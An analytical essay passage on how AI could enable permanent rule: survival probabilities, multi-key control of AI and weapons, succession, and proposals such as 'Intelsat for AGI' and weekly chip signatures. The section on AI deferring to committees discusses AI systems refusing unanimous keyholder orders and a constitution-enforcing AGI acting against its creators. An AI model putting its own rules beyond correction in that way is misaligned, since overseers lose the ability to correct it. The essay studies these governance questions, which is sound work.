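How long the government lasts depends on how quickly its risks fall. Suppose it has a 10% chance of collapsing in its first 10 years, another 10% chance in the next 20, and so on, with each period twice as long as the last. It then has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, but it will almost certainly collapse eventually. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. With a steady 1% risk every year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 23,000. The argument for permanent rule therefore assumes that the rulers keep getting better at removing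 threats, not just that they are secure today.

Holden Karnofsky had argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he counted lock-in among the weakest parts of that argument. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That report fills some of the gap, but evidence from past regimes can't test a claim about technology they did not have. MacAskill is not confident that the necessary events will occur, but he expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through developments other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

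### How a threshold affects reform

Sharing the keys makes reform harder, because several people who benefit from the arrangement have to agree to change it. Suppose each ruler independently has a 20% chance of coming to favour free elections in any decade. A single ruler then has a 20% chance of introducing them. Under a 3-of-5 rule the chance is about 6%, and under a 5-of-5 rule it is 0.03%.

The same figures apply if the change is to abolish elections. A high threshold helps preserve the constitution the group starts with, whether it is decent or bad. Real rulers also influence each other, so one who came to favour elections might persuade the rest.

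Keys could also stop insiders from removing a dictator, which is the most common way dictators lose power in Svolik's count. An army of obedient machines would make uprisings less likely too. The remaining causes, assassination and foreign intervention, are the two rarest. The public may lose less than this suggests, since a palace coup often just replaces one dictator with another. But quarrels among rulers can also give their opponents an opening, as the failed Soviet coup of August 1991 did.

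Whether shared control becomes permanent depends largely on what the machines do when the keyholders can't agree. If the machines need fresh approval to keep running, deadlock ends the regime. Rulers who wanted to stay in power forever would therefore choose machines that keep enforcing the last approved rules, so that the regime survives a deadlock.

### Death, inheritance and rivals

MacAskill calls death a natural brake on how long any power structure or set of values lasts. Replacing a dead keyholder's share is technically easy, but somebody has to decide who gets the new one.

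If keyholders name their own heirs, joint rule becomes a group of dynasties, and the other keyholders may have to choose between rival claimants. If the surviving keyholders choose the successor, a majority can gradually replace a minority with its own allies. In a group of five that usually splits three to two, the death of one dissenter lets the majority make it four to one. If the share belongs to a public office, whoever wins the office gets the share, which gives the public some influence if the elections are genuine.

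A group with no rule for replacing keyholders will eventually be unable to use its key. If each of five keyholders has a 3% chance of dying in any year, a 3-of-5 key will become unusable after about 26 years on average, when the third keyholder dies. A 5-of-5 key will last only about seven years on average. The keyholders would foresee this and could agree on a succession rule in time, but some might prefer to wait, because once two holders of a 3-of-5 key have died, each of the remaining three has a veto.

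Advanced technology might remove the problem of succession. MacAskill suggests that AI could help people greatly extend their lives or copy their minds into computers. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Joint rule would complicate this, because several copies of one keyholder might all claim the same share. Keyholders could instead design heirs with exactly their own preferences, but those heirs would also inherit the keyholders' disagreements with each other.

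Even if the rulers lasted indefinitely, their machines and cryptography would need replacing. A regime that had relied on elliptic-curve signatures would have had to start replacing them in 2026. Each replacement needs the keyholders' approval and reopens the question of who controls the new system. If the keyholders deadlocked, somebody who broke the old signatures might take command, which would end joint rule but might not make the public any better off. MacAskill expects such shocks to become rarer, because advanced AI would help rulers foresee disasters and avoid mistakes, and because new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once little was left to invent.

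Foreign rivals would remain a threat unless one country or alliance dominated the world. But even with several powers, borders and regimes might stop changing if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks defence could have this advantage in distant star systems, in which case whoever was most powerful when settlement began might keep them indefinitely.

His "Intelsat for AGI" is meant to have at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI, so that its developers have time to slow down and manage the dangers. That monopoly would also weaken outsiders who might otherwise challenge the project's members.

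Rulers may also change their minds. MacAskill accepts that even a world dictator might give up power, but thinks careful reflection is less likely in someone who never has to hear an opposing argument. Joint rulers would at least hear from each other. MacAskill also warns that people may one day be able to alter their own minds to make a belief or loyalty permanent, and that extremists might do this to prove their commitment. Joint rulers might demand it of one another for a more practical reason, since a partner who is incapable of wanting to break the bargain is safer.

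### Several rulers or one

MacAskill argues that anyone who becomes a world dictator is unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Several rulers sharing power can restrain the worst among them. In his plan for an international project, published by Forethought, he adds that democratic governments would demand checks on one another because each would fear losing power to the others. He also expects the median leader of such a group to be much less likely than a randomly chosen leader to want authoritarian rule.

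Suppose each of nine leaders has an independent 10% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. One leader picked at random has a 10% chance of wanting this, but the chance that at least five of the nine want it is less than 0.1%. The comparison is much less reassuring if the keyholders helped somebody seize power, because they weren't picked at random and their ambitions would probably be related.

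Several rulers can also make trades with each other. If one cares most about preserving wilderness and another about exploring space, each can concede what matters less to them, and both get more of what they want. MacAskill counts the loss of such trades between people with different moral views as a disadvantage of any dictatorship.

People without keys benefit from such trades only if some keyholder cares about them or needs something they have. Suppose a policy would benefit each of five keyholders by one unit and harm everyone else by ten. It does more harm than good, but all five keyholders gain, so it would pass even under a unanimity rule, which protects keyholders only from each other.

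The nine founding members of "Intelsat for AGI" have roughly a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill calls this membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one nation making all the decisions.

He does offer something to the countries left out. Those that agree not to train frontier models would share 10% of the project's equity, half divided equally by country and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of the world's population would get about 0.08% of the equity, compared with 52% for the US. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty, and to give them a fair share of newly valuable resources. But its members would decide by a two-thirds vote which countries qualified, and a country outside the project would have no key to enforce the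 promises.

### When AI systems defer to a committee

Forethought warns that a committee could stage a coup if AI systems deferred to it completely. This warning applies especially to keyholders who also interpret the rules. Suppose five keyholders must all agree to amend a ban on using military robots against citizens, but three of them can settle disputes about what the ban means. Those three could rule that protesters are foreign agents and therefore not covered, which would narrow the ban without the other two keyholders' consent.

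Forethought considers other ways to resolve unclear cases, but each has its own problem. AI systems could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, but the author might have intentions that others couldn't detect from the text. They could judge for themselves what the text reasonably means, but might then act on a loophole nobody had foreseen. Or they could predict what a committee would say if all its members were sane and acting in good faith. AI systems using this last approach would not obey a committee that baselessly claimed total power. Forethought finds it more promising than simply deferring to the committee, though less well defined.

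Its firmest recommendation is to put enormous effort and computing power into finding difficult cases in advance, including absurd and controversial ones, and testing both the rules and the models on them. For shared control, those tests should include orders that every keyholder has signed, such as a unanimous order to cancel an election. An AI system that refused such an order would protect the public from the keyholders, but it would also put some decisions beyond anyone's control, so a mistake in its rules could be very hard to correct. MacAskill's constitution-enforcing AGI is the extreme case, since it could enforce its creators' mistakes indefinitely, even against the creators themselves.

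### Stopping, expiry and removal

Joint rule is more likely to become permanent if the keyholders choose their own successors, can issue commands, have no fixed term and don't answer to anyone outside the group. The published designs differ on these points and leave several unspecified.

| Design | Who chooses the keyholders | Command or stop | Does it expire? | Can outsiders remove keyholders? |
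|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint approval of weapons orders (Forethought) | Not specified | Command | No term specified | Not specified; a court might block orders |
| Decryption key in "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | The plan names nine countries | Unlocks the model | Interim term | Voters can replace their own country's leaders |
| Kill switches in "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | The same nine countries | Stop | Interim term | Voters can replace their own country's leaders |
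| Weekly chip signatures (*d/acc*) | Not specified | Stop | Each permission lasts a week; the scheme has no end date | Not specified |

Buterin's three signing bodies could not use their keys to command an army or arrest an opponent. If a ruling group policed its country with AI running on industrial chips, any one of them could shut down those chips, but only by shutting down everyone else's too.

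Buterin warns in *d/acc* that when attack is easier than defence, somebody may pose as a protector and stay in power permanently. He also observes that a central authority set up for safety is often itself a source of danger, and he prefers technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good people are in charge.

A body with the power to stop an AI system could still use that power to rule. It could demand concessions each week in return for its signature, or refuse to sign ever again. Buterin intends only a temporary pause, but his proposal contains nothing to make the bodies start signing again.

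Two limits make the scheme a poor foundation for permanent rule, though they also weaken it as a safety measure. As ordinary computers caught up with today's industrial equipment, the signatures would control less and less of what AI could do. He also argues that slowing technology cannot work forever in a world that isn't totalitarian, because whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead.

### The promise to renegotiate

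Keyholders in "Intelsat for AGI" would have more to gain from staying, since their keys unlock the model itself. The draft treaty therefore describes its rules as interim and requires members to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI arrived in 2043, they would have only two years.

The original Intelsat also began with interim rules. According to Forethought's history of the organisation, the US started in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Its partners accepted this in return for a commitment to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the new rules capped the American share at 40% and, after a transition period, ended the role of COMSAT, the American company that managed the satellites. The US gave up its majority because it had promised to negotiate, and it had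 expected to lose ground.

The interim rules could easily have lasted longer. The treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required members to aim for a replacement by 1 January 1970, but also to consider making the interim arrangements permanent. Its last article kept those arrangements in force until a replacement took effect, which happened only in February 1973. If the talks had failed, the US would have kept its majority for as long as the treaty lasted. A dissatisfied government could leave on three months' notice, but had to pay what it owed.

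MacAskill's draft sets a deadline but has no provision for what happens if the members miss it. Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, so the US alone could block any amendment. The draft also lets an expert committee decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived. Members who wanted to keep the interim rules would have a reason to influence that committee, because a later arrival date could give them more time.

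The timing of the renegotiation is a more serious weakness. Controlling Intelsat did not let the US stop others from competing. Domestic satellite systems began competing with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones followed in the 1980s, and by the 1990s it was losing telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables. Governments privatised it in 2001. Members of an AGI project might be able to prevent that kind of competition, and they could have that ability for up to five years before renegotiating. By MacAskill's own reasoning about escape velocity, five years could be enough for them to secure their position for the next ten. He does aim to avoid locking in major decisions "where possible".

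Designers could make the deadline harder to ignore by issuing chip licences that run out on that date unless the new governing body signs fresh ones. But whoever controls updates to the chips could postpone the date. The member that would suffer least from a shutdown would have the strongest position in the talks, and everyone who depended on the AI would be at risk if the talks failed.

People outside the group would have more protection if the keyholders could not extend their own terms. Each key could expire after, say, four years unless an elected legislature or a group of governments outside the project signed its renewal. The same outsiders could confirm every new keyholder, so that a majority of keyholders could not fill empty seats with their friends. They could also remove a keyholder at the end of a term by not signing the renewal.

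The outsiders would then in effect be keyholders too, and the other keyholders would have a reason to bribe or arrest them. A legislature with several hundred members is harder to capture than a committee of five. But its refusal to renew the keys would matter only if the machines rejected expired keys and the keyholders could not change the software that enforced this.
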